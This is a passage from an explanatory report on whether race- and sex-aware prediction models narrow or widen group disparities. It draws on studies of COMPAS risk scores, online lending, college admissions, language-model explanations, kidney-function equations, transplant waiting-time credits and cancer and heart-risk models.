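|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing, marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
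| Credit default, sex | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee attrition, marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer attrition, marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

Separate cut-offs came closer to equal rates in every dataset. On the credit data, Zafar's method lowered the ratio and reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. The method relies on an approximation, so some of its poor results may not apply to other methods of this kind, but the theorem applies to all of them.

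Separate cut-offs also preserve the ranking within each group, and a decision-maker can set them so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a place. Disparate learning processes guarantee neither. They also distort the scores so that they no longer estimate anyone's chance of success. These processes work better when the features reveal more about the attribute, which gives developers a reason to collect data unrelated to the job, such as hair length.

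## Evidence from courts, lending and admissions

Researchers have compared aware and blind models on real records of defendants, borrowers and students. Few of these studies report introduced disparity, and most examine calibration, accuracy or the decisions that follow from the scores. Calibration results still indicate whether a model narrows or widens the gap between groups. If a blind model overstates the risk of the lower-risk group, the predicted gap is smaller than the gap in the data, and supplying the attribute widens it.

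### Women's risk scores in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without using the defendant's sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted how often men and women in Broward County, Florida, reoffended at each score. Fewer than 50% of the women who scored seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and the gap was about two points across the scale. The score overstates women's risk because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories.

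This result concerns calibration. COMPAS scores are ranks, so the gap between men's and women's scores isn't directly comparable to the gap in their reoffending rates. But if a court reads each score as the overall reoffending rate among defendants who received it, Elzayn and Goldin's identity applies. Women reoffend less often than men, both overall and at a given score, so the correction term has the same sign as the gap in the labels. Unless that term is more than twice as large as the gap, the sex-neutral scores narrow it. The scores then introduce no disparity, although they treat women too harshly.

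In Corbett-Davies and Goel's simple cost-benefit model, detaining a defendant is worthwhile when the defendant's risk of reoffending exceeds the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the cut-off is a 50% risk. A judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would then detain women who scored seven, even though their risk is below the cut-off. By taking sex into account, a court could detain fewer people, particularly women, and keep the public equally safe.

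Some judges already mentally adjust women's risk scores downward. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men, so every judge gets the corrected estimate. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Wisconsin as an example of practice but report no figures on how the separate tools changed detention or sentencing.

In the same county, however, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) found that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at similar rates. A court that read the scores as reoffending rates would therefore see a racial gap about as large as the one in the records. ProPublica had called the tool biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high score. Both findings can be true, since calibration does not guarantee equal error rates.

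### Rearrest as a label

These comparisons use recorded reoffending to stand in for actual reoffending, but an offense is recorded only if the police catch someone. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes how errors in these records can reinforce themselves. Police patrol areas with recorded crime, notice more crime there and add it to the records that justified the patrols. The paper cites research in which predictive policing algorithms produced this loop even from randomly generated crime histories. The similar rates for Black and white defendants therefore do not show that COMPAS measures their offending equally well.

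The objection applies to the result on sex only if police catch women less often than men who commit the same offences. If women and men with a score of seven really reoffend equally often, police would have to catch reoffending women less than five-sixths as often as reoffending men to produce recorded rates below 50% for women and above 60% for men. In that case, a sex-specific tool would copy the whole difference into its predictions.

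A gap in enforcement probably doesn't fully explain this, though. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women are also typically less likely than men with similar histories to commit a future violent crime, and arrests for violence are a more reliable label. The case for using sex as an input in Broward County would be stronger if the two-point difference also appeared when the label was a violent offence.

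### Risk and profit on a lending platform

Loan default is a more direct label than rearrest. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform funded in 2019. They had the repayment records and every variable in the lender's model, which was blind to race and sex. The platform had estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, using BISG, and their sex from their first names.

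The analysis began with the lender's profits. A lender that estimates risk correctly and sets its interest rates to match should earn similar returns on every group. A higher return on one group suggests that the lender overcharged that group.

Default rates are a poorer test because they can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same standard to everybody. If a lender estimates risk perfectly and accepts everyone below a 10% chance of default, a group with a larger share of its borrowers just under 10% will default more often.

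The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a blind model and an aware model on the lender's variables. The table shows the lender's actual returns, the blind model's errors, and the estimated effect of switching to the aware model.

| Group | Annual return | Blind estimate of default risk | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
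| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% | About right | +1 point | Little change |
| Black | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |

The aware model was calibrated for all the groups. Black borrowers and men defaulted more often than other borrowers, and the aware model corrected the blind model's understatement of both gaps. On the lending platform, switching to the aware model would help women but make credit harder to get and more expensive for Black borrowers. Leaving out race also narrowed the predicted racial gap in Yang and Dobbie's pretrial data.

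A developer looking only at accuracy would have missed all this. The model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 66.5% of the time without race and sex as inputs and 66.7% of the time with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

Coots and colleagues checked other explanations for the profit gaps. The lender's policy of seeking higher returns on riskier loans doesn't explain them, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups and so should have been more profitable. The gaps could also have arisen if men and Black borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only cheap offers, but they remained when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The researchers also found the same errors in the lender's own prices. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted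 more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

The aware model also has a weakness, because it received estimated probabilities of race rather than race itself. Coots and colleagues note that the true disparities may be larger. They cite other research that found errors in the same direction, including consumer credit scores that understate Black borrowers' risk and scores for subprime borrowers that overstate women's risk.

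Whether the correction is fair depends partly on why the blind model makes errors. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income and credit history may differ in whether friends and relatives can help them through a crisis. A lender that uses race as an input would then charge Black borrowers more for a disadvantage that some of them don't have. Measuring that support directly would avoid this, but it isn't clear how a lender would collect the information.

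### Simulated lending rules and flexible models

An earlier study reached a similar conclusion about sex by a different method. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, took a large public dataset from a global fintech lender and simulated what would happen under different laws. Kelley and colleagues compared three regimes:

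- The lender may collect applicants' sex and use it in the model.
- The lender may collect it but may not use it as an input.
- The lender may not collect it.

Prohibiting the use of sex substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit. Machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more accurate and more profitable. The study measured discrimination in simulated lending, so it did not directly test for introduced disparity in the scores.

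Kelley and colleagues also identified a cause that the theorem does not cover. In the machine-learning models, discrimination came from changes in training, because developers' procedures selected and constructed different features when sex was absent. In the traditional models, it came from the omitted variable, much as it does on the music course.

This explains why some remedies worked without sex as an input. Rebalancing the numbers of women and men in the training data reduced discrimination, as did taking sex into account when choosing the model's settings. Guessing applicants' sex from their other data reduced it further, with almost no loss of accuracy. Such a guess can improve an ordinary model, though not an optimal one.

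A flexible model might also infer an applicant's race when race is not an input. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examined this in US mortgage data by comparing traditional models of default with machine-learning models. It separated two ways a new model could change the gap between racial groups. "Triangulation" means reconstructing race from the permitted features. "Flexibility" means capturing more complicated relationships between those features and default, which could exist even if race played no further part.

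Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning in lending. In their simulated credit market, the new models increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups, mostly because the models were more flexible. Preventing a model from inferring race would therefore have removed only the smaller part of the increase.

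Their result concerns the raw gap. If a blind model understates the gap in defaults, its predicted gap will widen as it becomes more accurate, without exceeding the gap in the data. To detect introduced disparity, an auditor would also have to compare each group's average prediction with its default rate. That is harder when models are opaque. *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance* (Morse and Pence, 2020) warns that opacity and complexity can make illegal statistical discrimination easier. It also credits algorithms with reducing prejudice by loan officers and making loans available to people whom lenders had excluded.

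### Race in college admissions

Many colleges have wanted a diverse class as well as a successful one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that a college should predict success as accurately as it can, with race as an input, and apply its preference for fairness only when it chooses cut-offs. They tested the idea on records from a national survey that followed US students from eighth grade in 1988. Including race made it possible to improve equity and efficiency together.

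In a constructed example, 90% of applicants belong to group 0 and 10% to group 1. In both groups, half the applicants have high test scores and half have good school grades, and the two are unrelated. In group 0, 80% of applicants with high test scores succeed at college and 60% of the rest do, whatever their grades. In group 1, 80% of applicants with good grades succeed and 60% of the rest do, whatever their test scores.

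| Test score | Grades | Group 0 | Group 1 | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| High | Poor | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Low | Good | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Low | Poor | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the college admits the top half of group 1 according to the blind model, it picks those with high test scores, and 70% of them succeed. With the aware model, it picks those with good grades, and 80% succeed. The college admits the same number of students from group 1 either way, and group 0 loses nothing. It could also use the improvement to admit more students from group 1.

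Both models predict 0.7 on average in each group, so neither introduces a disparity. The benefit comes from ranking people correctly within their group. An aware model that only added a constant for race would not provide this benefit, because the constant would leave the order within each group unchanged.

Corbett-Davies and Goel, with three co-authors, develop the same argument in the 2023 journal version of their paper. They simulate a college that can admit a quarter of its one million applicants. One racial group has had fewer educational opportunities and is less well prepared on average. The college uses each applicant's test score and race to estimate their chance of graduating, and wants both a diverse class and a high graduation rate.

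Corbett-Davies and Goel then required the college to satisfy five formal definitions of fairness, one at a time. For every policy a definition allowed, some policy it ruled out did better on both goals. Counterfactual fairness was the most restrictive, because it made the college give every applicant the same chance of a place. The best unrestricted policies used accurate predictions with a separate cut-off for each group. US colleges can no longer adopt such policies, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against the use of race in admissions. The applicants in this study were also simulated.

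### Grades at ten public colleges

After that ruling, *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025) tested what colleges would lose by leaving race out. The study comes from ACT, maker of one of the two main US admissions tests, and covers 4,711 students who finished high school in 2021 and enrolled at ten public institutions in one southern state. The outcome was whether a student's first-year grades averaged C or better.

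Sanchez fitted two logistic regressions to 3,298 of the students. Both included high school grades, ACT scores, sex, family income and facts about the school, but only one included race. Sanchez then tested both models on the remaining 1,413 students.

| Measure | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all students | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy, African American students | 69.4% | 69.4% |
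| Accuracy, low-income students | 80.9% | 79.7% |
| Correct ranking of a random pair | 78.8% | 79.1% |

The last row gives the chance that the model ranks a student who reached a C average above one who did not. Each of the two accuracy differences amounts to about four students. A more complex machine-learning model, with training data reweighted to represent smaller groups, performed no better. Sanchez concludes that excluding race introduces no notable bias and may make the predictions fairer.

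The figures support the claim about accuracy better than the claim about bias. All five of the study's fairness measures compare yes-or-no predictions, such as the share of each group that the model predicts will reach a C. None compares a group's average predicted chance with its actual success rate, so the study tests neither introduced disparity nor the calibration of the scores. The F1 scores that Sanchez cites in favour of leaving race out are also wrong. They are given as 0.224 and 0.242, but the precision and recall in the same table imply about 0.90 for both models.

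The study's coefficients suggest that race did carry some information. For a white student with an 80% chance of reaching a C average, the model with race predicts a chance of about 75% for an African American student with the same grades, test score and background, and about 85% for a Hispanic student. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level by itself, but the race terms together improve the fit to the training data by more than chance would normally explain (p ≈ 0.003, calculated from the reported likelihoods).

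The blind regression would therefore tend to overrate African American students, as in the older SAT studies, and underrate Hispanic students. Adding race as an input would lower the predictions for African American students, as it did for Black borrowers on the lending platform.

Even if each group's average prediction were correct, predictions for some students would still be much less reliable. Both regressions are 13 to 14 points less accurate for African American students than for the whole test group. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, 2023) likewise found that models of college success are less accurate for racially minoritised students, and that common methods of reducing bias generally fail to eliminate the disparities.

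### Stated and withheld attributes in language models

Organisations can now give a language model a person's file with or without their sex and race. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how that choice affects the explanations people receive after an unfavourable decision. They used records of German loan applicants from the 1970s, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and US law students.

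For each dataset they trained a random forest without the protected attributes and selected 100 people for whom it predicted a bad outcome. Five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then wrote an explanation for each person. The instructions listed the three features that had counted most and stated that the random forest had not used the protected attributes. Each language model wrote under three conditions:

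- The person's file included the real attribute.
- The file omitted the attribute.
- The file gave a different value, such as female for a man, and left everything else the same.

When the file included the attribute, the language models explained less to some groups or described them more negatively. These groups had historically faced discrimination, or people stereotypically associate them with worse outcomes. Withholding the attribute removed most of these differences, but not differences in truthfulness. Those arose because some feature values, which were more common in certain groups, led the models to make plausible but false statements. A more faithful language model eliminated that problem.

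Adding the attribute created differences between groups here, but this does not contradict the theorem, which concerns a model that learns from the relevant outcomes how much the attribute matters. The language models had to explain a decision in which the attribute had played no part, so any use they made of it came from associations learned elsewhere.

The experiment also measured explanations and left the decisions unchanged. Some of the language models, including GPT-4o mini, were several generations old when the study appeared, so newer ones may behave differently. To test for introduced disparity more directly, researchers could ask a language model for each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, first with sex stated and then with it omitted, and compare the average answers for women and men with their actual repayment rates.

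## Evidence from medicine

For decades, US doctors used standard equations that took a patient's race as an input. Since 2020, medical societies have removed race from several of them, while researchers have found that some risk models are less accurate for minority patients without it. The case for removal is best documented for the equation that estimates kidney function.

### How race entered the kidney equation

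The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. To measure it directly, doctors infuse a substance into the patient and track how fast the kidneys clear it. They therefore usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes how race became part of the estimate of kidney function. In 1999, researchers fitted an equation to 1,070 patients with kidney disease and tested it on another 558. Black patients had more creatinine in their blood than white patients of the same age, sex and measured kidney function (GFR), so the researchers multiplied Black patients' estimates by a constant, 1.21 in the later standard version. To explain the difference, they suggested that Black people have more muscle on average,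 citing studies that Mohottige and colleagues consider badly flawed. Study staff had classified the patients by race, probably from their skin colour, and the analysis counted Hispanic and Asian patients as white. A 2009 equation, fitted to a larger pool of patients, lowered the multiplier to 1.159.

The 2009 equation is an aware model with an unusually good label, because a direct measurement of GFR doesn't depend on anyone's past decisions. On new patients, however, the equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others, according to HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* (2021). (A unit is one millilitre per minute for a standard body size.)

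One possible reason is that the Black participants in the training data were not typical. Many came from a study of people with high blood pressure but no diabetes, nearly half of whom had incomes below $15,000 a year. Mohottige and colleagues also cite studies in South Africa and Ghana in which the US equations were substantially wrong.

Overestimating kidney function can delay treatment. US patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated GFR falls to 20 or when they start dialysis. The equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159, so a Black patient had an estimate of 20 when a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex would have had an estimate of 17.3. Mohottige and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,658 Black patients that found they would have reached the threshold 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier.

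### What the 2021 equation changed

In 2020 and 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations compared 26 ways of estimating GFR. Supporters of the multiplier feared that dropping it would lower the estimates for Black patients and lead doctors to give them too little chemotherapy, withhold the diabetes drug metformin or exclude them from clinical trials. Opponents pointed to late diagnosis and unequal access to transplants among Black patients, who already had much higher rates of kidney failure. The task force recommended a new creatinine equation without race.

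Researchers refitted the 2021 equation to the data rather than deleting the multiplier from the old one, which would have scored everybody as non-Black. Refitting produces a blind model that blends the two groups, so the 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others, as the review *CYSTATIN C* reports. The old equation's larger error was an overestimate for Black patients, so the change reversed that error's direction but did not eliminate it.

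The choice of equation can reverse the gap between groups. In a European study, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, the 2009 equation, which includes a race term, gave participants of African Surinamese and Ghanaian origin average estimates 3 to 5 units higher than those of other participants. Without the race term, their averages were about 9 to 10 units lower.

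Changing the equation also changes who is diagnosed with chronic kidney disease. Mohottige and colleagues cite an estimate that deleting the old multiplier would give about one million more Black adults the diagnosis. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that the 2021 equation would remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults. Williams also argues that the original race-based formula led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. The later overestimates in Black patients are a reason not to keep the 2009 version unchanged, but they don't show that a race-blind equation is more accurate.

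A better blood test can avoid this trade-off. The kidneys also filter a protein called cystatin C, whose level depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does. In *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024) pooled 12 studies with 44,721 participants. Equations based on cystatin C alone overestimated GFR by an average of 0.5 units in Black participants and underestimated it by 0.1 in others, and neither error was statistically significant. Creatinine equations varied much more in Black participants, from an overestimate of 9.0 units to an underestimate of 12.3. The underestimate came from an old equation with the multiplier deleted.

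Adding race to the cystatin C equation during its development didn't improve the estimates, so race had no detectable value of information once cystatin C was used. However, cystatin C alone is no more precise than creatinine for individual patients. According to *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR* (2021), a race-free equation that combines the two is more accurate than one that uses either alone, with smaller differences between groups.

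### Giving back waiting time

The US transplant network required hospitals to use the race-free equation from July 2022. From January 2023, it also required them to search the old records of Black patients on their waiting lists and credit those patients with the waiting time they had lost because of the multiplier. Hospitals still had to use race to make this correction, because they needed to know whose estimates the multiplier had raised.

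Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's results among 181,314 transplant candidates, as HealthDay (2026) reports. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 years of credit. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to the others. A general increase in the supply of kidneys would not easily explain a rise in only one group, although the study was not a randomised trial.

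Of the candidates who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study, though some would have had one anyway, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had learned of their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, and some hospitals may have lacked the resources to find old test results.

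Missing records were the main obstacle to restoring Black patients' waiting time at a large Chicago transplant centre. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 Black patients whom the national system had flagged as possibly eligible. Only 109 regained waiting time, an average of 2.7 years each, and 104 did not because the centre could not find a qualifying laboratory result.

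### Lung function and heart disease

Spirometry measures how much air a person can breathe out. Doctors compare the result with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group, published separate reference equations for different ethnic groups, with lower expected values for Black people than for white people. The group later produced a single race-neutral set, which the American Thoracic Society recommended in 2023. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US government, lists the race-based lung and kidney equations among the tools that perpetuated or worsened disparities.

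The lung equations predict what is normal, so a model given race as an input can be accurate and still hide a problem. Suppose a Black patient breathes out 3.0 litres. If the expected value for everyone is 4.0 litres, the patient is at 75% of normal. If the expected value for Black patients is 3.5 litres, the patient is at 86%, and a doctor who looks for results below 80% will see nothing wrong. If pollution or poverty has lowered the average for Black people, a model that reproduces their average counts that damage as normal. But a race-neutral standard doesn't help every Black patient, since a lower percentage can support a disability claim but may also lead a surgeon to rule out an operation.

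Heart risk equations predict illness itself. The 2013 US equations had separate formulas for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and guidelines allowed doctors to use the white formulas for everybody else. The American Heart Association's newer equations, called PREVENT, leave race out. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, describe redeveloping a model without race in this way as the preferred way to build a blind model, because developers can add other inputs that carry some of the same information as race. PREVENT includes kidney function and, optionally, a neighbourhood deprivation score. Because the developers also changed the data and other inputs, comparing the old and new equations would not isolate the effect of removing race.

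### Predicting whether colorectal cancer will return

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of leaving race out of a model. The data cover 4,230 patients in a Southern California health system who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. Doctors could use the model's predictions to decide how closely to monitor each patient.

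The researchers built a blind model and three aware ones. The simplest aware model added race and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The second let race change the effect of every input, and the third used a separate model for each group.

The blind model was well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for Black patients. It tended to underestimate risk for high-risk Black patients and overestimate it for low-risk ones. The simplest aware model largely corrected this. The two more elaborate ones had worse overall calibration, probably because the groups were small. Small groups were also a problem in the fair-use tests on clinical data.

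The next table shows the results when doctors closely monitor everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. "Missed" is the share of patients with a recurrence whose predicted risk was below 5%, and "false alarms" is the share of patients without a recurrence whose predicted risk was above 5%. The aware columns show the simplest aware model.

| Group | Missed, blind | Missed, aware | False alarms, blind | False alarms, aware |
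|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that adding race as an input made the model fairer on several measures, including calibration and missed recurrences. But it did not reduce the total number of missed recurrences. The reported rates imply that the model with race caught about nine more recurrences among minority patients and missed about ten more among white patients. Adding race also widened the gap in false-alarm rates between the best and worst groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points.

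One of the improvements in equality came partly from ranking Black patients less accurately. The model without race ranked them more accurately than any other group, so the drop in accuracy when race was added brought the groups closer together.

The blind model also scored slightly higher on the study's measure of clinical usefulness, which weighs recurrences caught against unnecessary monitoring. It achieved 65.4% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 64.6% for the simplest aware model. Adding race lowered the benefit for Black and white patients and raised it for Hispanic and Asian patients. Monitoring every Hispanic patient would have worked better than using any of the four models. These differences are small, and the study gives no margins of error for them. It therefore provides better evidence that adding race improves calibration than that it improves care.

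### When family history means less for one group

On the music course, the initial test was a weaker sign of aptitude for women than for men. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a similar pattern in real medical data. They studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years.

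A family history of the cancer normally raises a person's risk. Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than white participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but a smaller share reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%), and more said they didn't know. A "no" in a Black patient's record may therefore mean only that a doctor never asked or that relatives' cancers were never diagnosed.

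White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer compared with other white participants of similar age. For Black participants, the ratio was 0.98, so reported family history was almost no help in predicting their risk. A model that used the inputs of a standard risk calculator, but not race, applied the same ratio of 1.26 to everyone. It gave family history too little weight for white people and too much for Black people.

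The aware model included race and an interaction between race and family history. Its predicted odds, compared with those of a white person who reported no family history and was otherwise similar, were:

| Group | No reported family history | Reported family history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants, and adding race improved calibration for both. It also raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. About 72% of the cancers were in Black participants, so the blind model would have directed too few Black participants to screening. As on the lending platform, ranking accuracy barely changed. For Black participants, the share of pairs ranked in the correct order rose from 60.8% to 61.1%.

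Unreported family history alone can't explain why family history had no predictive value for Black participants. Suppose 8.4% of them had a family history, it raised their odds by a factor of 1.74, and only 5.9% reported it. The measured odds ratio would still be about 1.7, because few of those who answered "no" would have a family history. Mistaken reports of cancer, differences in screening or chance must account for most of the drop. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting could contribute, and they found the same pattern when they coded the answers differently. Whatever the cause, the aware model improves predictions if the pattern holds in new patients.

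*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* fitted separate models to European American and African American patients. Family history was a useful predictor in the model for European American patients, but the selection procedure left it out of the model for African American patients. In a pooled model, race had almost no effect as a separate term, so a developer who added race without an interaction term would have missed this difference.

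### Why better predictions changed few decisions

Coots and colleagues asked how much patients gain when a model uses race. They studied whether to recommend statins to prevent heart disease, drugs to prevent breast cancer, and CT scans to detect lung cancer. For each decision, they took a recommended race-aware model and assumed that its risk estimates were correct. They calculated the race-blind prediction by averaging the model's predictions for each racial group, weighted by how likely a person with the same other features was to belong to that group.

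The heart disease and breast cancer analyses used national health surveys from 2011 to 2018, and the lung cancer analysis used a screening trial with about 54,000 participants. The blind models underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people. They overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people and of lung cancer for Hispanic people. Predictions for white people changed little, because white people were the largest group and had the most influence on the averages.

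To turn these errors into consequences, the researchers gave a value of 1 to treating or screening someone who has or will develop the disease, and subtracted a cost c for every person treated or screened. If a person's risk is r, the expected gain is

r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × (−c) = r − c

Treatment is worthwhile when r is greater than c, so c is the best cut-off. The researchers therefore took c from the cut-offs in the medical guidelines, shown below. Net benefit is the total gain compared with treating or screening nobody.

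| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 7.5% over 10 years | 1.67% over 5 years | 2.0% over 5 years |
| Same recommendation with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

An extra net benefit of 2.0 per 10,000 people is worth as much as treating two more people who would develop heart disease, with no downside. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 in net benefit for any of the diseases.

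The gains are small for two reasons. A corrected prediction changes the recommendation only if it crosses the cut-off, and few people are close enough to it. Those who cross it have little to gain, because at the cut-off the benefits of treatment equal its drawbacks. With a cut-off of 7.5%, someone whose risk is 8.5% but whom the blind model puts at 7% misses a treatment whose expected gain is only 8.5% − 7.5%, or 0.01. If the recommendation changes for 2% of people and their average gain is 0.01, the total is 2 per 10,000, which matches the result for heart disease.

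Per-person averages can make a public health gain look smaller than it is, because 2.0 per 10,000 is 200 per million. The analysis also assumes that the aware models are right. If they exaggerate racial differences, as the kidney equation did, the true benefit of using race is smaller and could be negative. For breast cancer, the survey did not record family history, so the researchers generated it at random from the rates for each racial group.

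### When treatment is scarce

The second reason fails when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. The cut-off then depends on supply, and people just below it may miss out on a large benefit.

Coots and colleagues imagine that statins are limited to people with a heart risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, although treatment is worthwhile for anyone above 7.5%. Suppose the blind model estimates a Black patient's risk at 11% when it is 14%, and a white patient's at 12.5% when it is 11.5%. The white patient then gets the statin. Using race would move it to the Black patient, who would gain 14 − 7.5 = 6.5 points, while the white patient would lose 11.5 − 7.5 = 4. The net gain is 2.5 points, which is smaller than the effect on either patient.

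In this scenario, using race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, compared with 533 under the blind model. That figure doesn't include the losses of lower-risk patients in other groups who would no longer receive a statin. For breast cancer, the gains stayed small even under scarcity.

Tipton and colleagues reviewed three studies of illness-severity scores, which hospitals could have used to allocate scarce equipment such as ventilators to patients with better chances of survival. None of the scores used race, and all overestimated the risk of death for Black patients compared with white patients. Hospitals that used the scores this way could have wrongly given Black patients lower priority.

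### Objections to using race in medicine

Critics object that race is a poor stand-in for the causes of disease. People in one racial category differ in ancestry, income, diet and exposure to discrimination, and the categories vary between countries. Mohottige and colleagues point out that the 2009 kidney equation combined US and European data without a consistent definition of who was Black. A race term also applies the same correction to everyone in a category, including people the underlying cause does not affect.

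The best reply is to measure the cause where possible. Measuring cystatin C did this for the kidney equation, and better records could do it for family history. In *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, Zink told Madhusoodanan that race adjustment might be unnecessary if a dataset had reliable family histories. Social measures can be harder to substitute for race. When Zink and colleagues added education, household income and health insurance to their model, family history still predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black participants.

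A second objection is that including race in an equation encourages doctors to think of racial groups as biologically distinct. Defenders reply that a statistical difference can reflect racism, poor access to care or bad records, and that a model can correct for these without assuming anything about biology. They are right about the mathematics, but the history of the kidney equation shows that the worry is reasonable. Researchers found a difference in creatinine that they could not explain and attributed it to muscle on weak evidence. That idea then helped justify a race term for two decades.

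Coots and colleagues also mention the risk of stigma, which their measure of net benefit does not include. For an ordinary decision about statins, the gain from using race is 2.0 per 10,000, so a modest loss of trust among patients could outweigh it. The same loss would be a weaker reason to omit race when treatment is scarce and the gain for Black patients is 80 per 10,000.

Adding race as an input could worsen a disparity that comes from a biased label. Tipton and colleagues describe a widely used model that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. It did not use race, but it predicted lower costs for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, so fewer Black patients would qualify. With race added, an accurate model of costs would also learn any remaining difference in spending between the groups. The remedy is to predict health needs instead of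 costs. Zink and colleagues' case for including race applies when a feature is unreliable but the label is sound.

A label can be accurate and still describe the wrong outcome. Black women in the United States develop breast cancer less often than white women but are 40% more likely to die of it. A model that uses race to predict who will get the disease can therefore give Black women lower priority. Choosing a different label can reverse this effect. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* compared models with and without race. The model with race was calibrated in every group and identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer. The model without race overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others.

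### Old corrections in new data

Removing race from an equation does not remove its effects from past medical records. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, analyse four ways in which race correction can enter a medical AI system:

- The system receives a measurement that someone has already adjusted for race.
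- It receives race directly.
- It infers race from proxies.
- Developers train separate models for different races.

The paper argues that the obvious fix doesn't eliminate bias in any of its cases, often because old practices have shaped the data. It analyses scenarios, so it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

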